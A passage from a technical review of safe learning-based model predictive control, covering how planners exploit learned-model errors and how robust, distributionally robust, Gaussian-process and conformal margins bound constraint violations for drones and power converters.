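A model can become inaccurate as conditions change. *Learning-Augmented Online Control for Decarbonizing Water Infrastructures* (2025) tests several controllers for water supply under conditions unlike those in the training data. MPC with a learned forecast violated the safety constraint most often. A policy trained with a safety constraint sometimes did worse than one trained without it, because its constraint applied only on average over the training conditions. One controller that enforces the constraint at run time, relative to a baseline controller, never violated it.

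A controller can also adjust its margin as conditions change. *A Risk-Aware Adaptive Robust MPC with Learned Uncertainty Quantification* (Li, 2025) simulates a power converter over 110,000 steps while the size of the disturbances varies between 0.5 and 2.5 times a baseline. The converter had to satisfy its constraint 99% of the time. An earlier method that learns its margins by regression was too cautious when disturbances were small, but its satisfaction rate fell to 85% when conditions changed. Li's controller stayed close to 99% throughout. It widens its margin when the state too often enters a buffer zone just inside the limit, which provides far more feedback than actual violations would.

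The simulation is better evidence than Li's convergence theorem, because the update rule in the proof has the wrong sign and would narrow the margin after a near miss. The method also sets a target for the long-run share of unsafe steps, which suits a converter better than a drone that a single crash can destroy.

### A planner that searches for the model's mistakes

The failures described so far would affect even a plan picked at random. An optimiser makes them worse because it selects plans with favourable predicted outcomes, and some of those predictions are favourable only because the model is wrong.

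Suppose the planner considers 1,000 plans that would all break a constraint, each with a true safety margin of $-1$. The model predicts each margin with an independent, normally distributed error whose standard deviation is 0.5. A plan looks safe if its error is at least $+1$, or two standard deviations. About 2.3% of the plans, or 23, look safe, and the planner chooses among those. A test on random plans would find that the model approves only 2.3% of unsafe plans, but every plan the planner can choose here is unsafe.

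If the search also includes ten truly safe plans, each with a margin of 0.2, about seven of them look safe, so roughly three quarters of the approved plans are still unsafe. The unsafe plans may also have lower predicted costs, since they can cut corners more closely. Searching more plans makes this worse, but a better model helps a great deal. With an error standard deviation of 0.25, the expected number of unsafe plans that look safe would fall from 23 to 0.03.

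In a real model, similar plans have similar errors, so 1,000 plans give the planner fewer than 1,000 independent chances to find one that looks safer than it is. But when it finds one, the neighbouring plans also look safer than they are. The total-variation inequality still holds for whichever plan the planner picks, because it bounds the difference in probability for every event. The bound is so loose because it must allow for the event on which the two distributions differ most.

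*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) calls a model exploitable if one policy scores higher than another in the model but lower in the real system. For systems with finitely many states and actions, the paper proves that almost any imperfect model is exploitable if the planner can vary its policy continuously. The only exceptions are models that rank all policies correctly and cases where every policy has the same value. Considering only nearly optimal policies does not prevent exploitability.

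Some of these reversals are too small to matter. The paper therefore asks how far ahead a planner can look before a reversal can exceed a chosen size $\varepsilon$ under both models. Let $\delta$ be the largest total-variation distance between the real and predicted next-state distributions, and scale rewards to lie between 0 and 1. The longest safe horizon is

$$H=\frac{(1+\varepsilon)+\sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)^2+4\varepsilon/\delta}}{2},$$

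where the horizon means $1/(1-\gamma)$ for a discount factor $\gamma$. With $\varepsilon=1$ and $\delta=1\%$, the planner can look 11 steps ahead. Looking 101 steps ahead requires $\delta=0.01\%$, so a horizon about ten times as long needs a model 100 times as accurate. The theorem concerns total reward, so it applies to safety only if violations reduce the reward.

The experimental evidence is mixed. *Post-Hoc Robustness for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) improves a trained policy by planning through a learned model of a simulated robot arm. The paper compared planning with and without a rule that cuts rollouts short where the networks disagree, and concluded that exploitation of model errors is a real danger. *Dream-MPC* (2026), by contrast, found only small differences between predicted and actual returns in a swing-up task with a simulated two-link pendulum. The paper attributes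 this to its short horizon and replanning at every step, and notes that models of other tasks may be less accurate.

Younger (2026) points out in *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* that the danger is greater for a model trained only on recorded data, because no new experience can correct its predictions for untried actions. Younger's planner starts from a sampled plan and improves it using the model's derivatives. On two simulated navigation tasks, it had fewer violations than planners that drew 128 times as many random samples, though the difference was not statistically significant. Without the sampled starting plan, it was markedly less safe. The planner can also certify that a plan satisfies the learned barrier condition at every step and is locally optimal. However, it enforces safety in the learned model rather than in the environment, as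 Younger notes, so a certified plan can still hit a wall if the model misplaces it.

### Separate models for cost and safety

The oldest defence considered here keeps the learned model out of the constraints. In *Provably Safe and Robust Learning-Based Model Predictive Control*, Aswani, Gonzalez and colleagues (2011) run each candidate action sequence through a learned model to predict the cost and through a fixed linear model to check the constraints. A bounded set $W$ accounts for everything the linear model leaves out.

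Suppose the learned model predicts an air current beside the wall that would save battery. If $W$ allows an error of 3 centimetres per step, the drone needs a long-run margin of 15 centimetres, as in the earlier example, so it may use the current only where its planned path keeps that margin. If the current does not exist, the drone wastes some battery but stays in the corridor. Aswani and colleagues prove that if the planning problem has a solution now, it will have one at every later step and the constraints will hold, however bad the learned model is.

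Checking constraints with the learned model could make the controller more cautious. The worst-case error around the fixed model is 3 centimetres. If the learned correction can be up to 2 centimetres in either direction, the worst-case error around the corrected model is $3+2=5$ centimetres. This assumes that nobody knows whether the correction is accurate. A proven bound on the learned model's own error could reduce the margin.

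The defence depends entirely on $W$. Aswani and colleagues argue that assuming a bound is not restrictive, because a continuous error on a limited range of states and actions always has one, but this doesn't give the bound's size. They suggest estimating it from the errors left after fitting the model, which again covers only the conditions in the data. Because the margin is fixed, better data can improve the drone's battery use but can never let it fly closer to the wall.

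### Confidence tubes and sampled functions

A Gaussian process can narrow the margin where data are plentiful. Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues (2019), in *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration and Reinforcement Learning*, start with a known approximate model and learn its error $g$, with an estimate $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$. The method assumes that

$$|\mu(s,a)-g(s,a)|\le\beta\,\sigma(s,a)$$

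holds with high probability wherever the controller uses it, over the whole time that the system operates.

The controller uses these intervals to compute a tube of possible trajectories. It plans a performance trajectory and a safety trajectory that begin with the same action. The whole tube around the safety trajectory must satisfy the constraints and end in a region where a known backup controller can take over. The method therefore resembles a predictive safety filter, except that it optimises performance and safety together.

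The width of the tube depends on how irregular the unknown error can be. In the theory that Koller and colleagues use,

$$\beta=B+4\lambda\sqrt{\gamma_n+1+\ln(1/\delta)},$$

where $B$ bounds the complexity of $g$, $\lambda$ describes the measurement noise, $\gamma_n$ measures how much $n$ observations can reveal about $g$, and $\delta$ is the permitted probability of failure. With $B=2$, $\lambda=0.1$, $\gamma_n=10$ and $\delta=1\%$, $\beta$ is about 3.6. If the true complexity is 4, $\beta$ should be 5.6 and the tube is a third too narrow. The designer has to choose $B$ in advance, and the data may not show that it is too small.

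If the assumptions hold, the probability of ever breaking a constraint stays below $\delta$ however long the system runs. The bound can cover the whole run because the theory treats the real system as deterministic. The unknown function never changes, so the intervals either contain it for the whole run or they do not. Random gusts add a new risk at every step, and unbounded gusts would rule out this kind of guarantee.

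A designer can instead draw complete functions from the Gaussian process and require the plan to be safe under each of them. Vignola and colleagues do something similar for policies. If the true function is also a random draw from the same distribution, then by the argument about 19 gusts, a plan with one relevant decision variable that is safe under 19 sampled functions has at most a 5% chance of being unsafe under the true one.

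This 5% differs from a 5% risk of a strong gust because the gust changes at every step, while the unknown function stays the same all day. If that function is worse than all 19 samples, the drone may break the constraint every time it passes the same place. The samples also share the assumptions of the Gaussian process. If the process assumes that airflow changes smoothly but there is a sharp jet beside a vent, probably none of the sampled functions will contain the jet, even with 19,000 samples instead of 19.

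### Planning for a set of distributions

Distributionally robust MPC, which Sun and colleagues use, requires the constraint to hold for every distribution in a set around the estimated one. The simplest set contains all distributions within a given total-variation distance. If the target risk is 5% and the distance is 2%, the plan's risk under the estimated distribution can be at most 3%. But if the estimated spread is too small by a factor of 1.5, the set needs a distance of about 19% to include the true distribution, and no plan can then meet a 5% target.

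Sun and colleagues use the Gelbrich distance, which compares means and covariances. In one dimension, it is the square root of the sum of the squared differences in mean and standard deviation. If the mean and standard deviation are both wrong by half the estimated standard deviation, as in the last row of the table above, the distance is $\sqrt{0.5^2+0.5^2}\approx0.71$ estimated standard deviations.

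The required margin then depends on what the designer assumes about the shape of the distribution. Suppose the estimated standard deviation is 5 centimetres and the target risk is 5%:

| Distributions covered | Margin |
|---|---|
| The estimated normal distribution | 8 cm |
| Normal distributions within a distance of 0.71 | 15 cm |
| All distributions within a distance of 0.71 | 38 cm |

A two-metre-wide corridor has room for a 38-centimetre margin on each side, but a narrow doorway may not. The wider margin protects against heavy tails as well as errors in the mean and spread, but only for distributions inside the set, whose size the designer has to choose. Data can help with that choice, but only if they come from the conditions in which the drone will fly.

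### Calibrating the model on errors it has made

Conformal prediction sets a margin by ranking the learned model's past errors on data it did not train on, as Vogel and colleagues did with sampled deviations. The new error must be exchangeable with the old ones, meaning that every ordering of all the errors, old and new, is equally likely. This condition usually fails in a running controller, because the planner chooses which states to visit and each state depends on the one before.

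*Safety Beyond the Training Data* (Srinivasan, Leeman and Chou, 2026) gives more weight to errors recorded near the planned state and action. The planned point itself has a weight of 1, and the method treats its unknown error as infinite. Suppose there are 50 recorded errors and the permitted failure rate is 10%. If each error has a weight of 0.5, the planned point's share of the total weight is $1/26$, or 4%, and the method gives a finite margin. Further from the data, where each error has a weight of 0.1, the share is $1/6$, or 17%. This exceeds 10%, so the margin becomes infinite and the controller cannot certify a plan through that state.

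That is a sensible response to missing data, but the guarantee still contains an unknown term. If $\alpha$ is the permitted failure rate, the margin covers the next error with a probability of at least

$$1-\alpha-\sum_i\tilde w_i\,\mathrm{TV}_i,$$

where $\tilde w_i$ is the share of recorded error $i$ in the total weight. $\mathrm{TV}_i$ measures how much the joint distribution of the errors changes when that error and the new one swap places. Nobody can calculate this for a state the drone has not yet visited. For a whole plan, Srinivasan and colleagues add the failure probabilities of all the steps, along with further terms for the width of the tube. If each of ten steps has a permitted failure rate of 1% and another 2% for these unknown terms, the guarantee for the plan is only 70%.

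Their theorem also assumes that the visited states and actions are independent of the calibration data. This is hard to satisfy when the planner uses margins from those data to choose where to go. It could favour a region because the recorded errors there happened to be small, which is another form of the selection problem in the example with 1,000 plans. In simulations of a car and a quadcopter, the method was safer than MPC with a fixed error bound or no bound, so it can still be useful where the theorem does not strictly apply.

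*Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) uses conformal prediction to set the level of ensemble disagreement above which a filter treats a transition as unfamiliar. The resulting guarantee limits how often the filter rejects familiar transitions, but not how often it accepts unfamiliar ones. According to the paper, a strict version of the method often accepted unfamiliar transitions because the disagreement estimates were noisy.

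### How much model error PECTS can absorb

For PECTS, Kaypak and colleagues state exactly how accurate the learned model must be. The planner requires the predicted barrier value, after an allowance for random spread, to be at least $\kappa$ times the present value. Let $\nu$ be the amount by which an action exceeds this requirement. The barrier condition then holds on the real vehicle if

$$\nu\;\ge\;L_h\,(\varepsilon_\mu+\varepsilon_\sigma),$$

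where $L_h$ is the Lipschitz constant of the barrier, $\varepsilon_\mu$ bounds the error in the predicted mean, and $\varepsilon_\sigma$ bounds how far the model understates the spread.

In the earlier example, a drone 40 centimetres from the wall needed a value of at least 0.380, and the accepted action had 0.381. With $L_h=1$, the condition is guaranteed to hold only if the two errors add up to at most 1 millimetre. If they add up to 3 millimetres, the real expected value could be as low as 0.378, which would violate the condition.

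A small shortfall matters if it recurs. With $\kappa=0.95$ and no model error, the lower limit on the average barrier value shrinks toward zero but never reaches it. If the shortfall is 2 millimetres at every step, the limit falls from 0.4 to zero in 47 steps, less than a second at the 50 steps per second used in the PECTS experiments. The vehicle may still be in the safe set then, but the proof no longer guarantees that even its average barrier value is nonnegative.

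Kaypak and colleagues assume that the two errors are bounded but do not estimate the bounds, which are unknown in practice. Training encourages a positive $\nu$ at states the robot has visited, but nothing shows that $\nu$ is large enough, especially at new states. The disagreement between networks is not a safe substitute for $\varepsilon_\mu$, since in the ensemble that Singh tested it was 8.3 times smaller than the actual one-step error. PECTS uses different networks, so its factor may differ and would need to be measured.

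### A wrong model can be optimal without being safe

These requirements are compatible with Gros and Zanon's theorem that MPC with a wrong model can still choose the best action, because the theorem is about costs, which need only rank the actions correctly. Predicting 16 joules too few for every action does no harm, since the ranking stays the same. But if the model always predicts that the drone will be 20 centimetres farther from the wall than it really is, the drone can crash even though the error is consistent.

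Supporters of learning from costs can reply that safety can be expressed as a cost, as when Cordiano and colleagues penalize each failed run. With the right penalty, a wrong model could in principle lead to the best policy within the risk limit.

This reply is good on the question of whether such a controller exists, but it does not help an engineer tell whether a particular controller has learned the right costs, because the controller's own predictions are no longer evidence. In the halved-model example, the model predicts that the drone will be 60 centimetres from the centreline, when it would really be 120. The total-variation distance between the predicted and real positions is close to 1, so even if all 4,300 sampled trajectories stay inside the corridor, the inequality allows any real risk up to 100%. A safety claim based on the model's predictions therefore needs a bound on the model's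 error.

The alternative is to test the finished controller on the real system. If 3,000 independent runs pass without a violation, the risk per run is below about 0.1% with 95% confidence, however wrong the model is. This bound holds only for the controller and conditions tested, so a learner that keeps updating its parameters would need a new test after each update.
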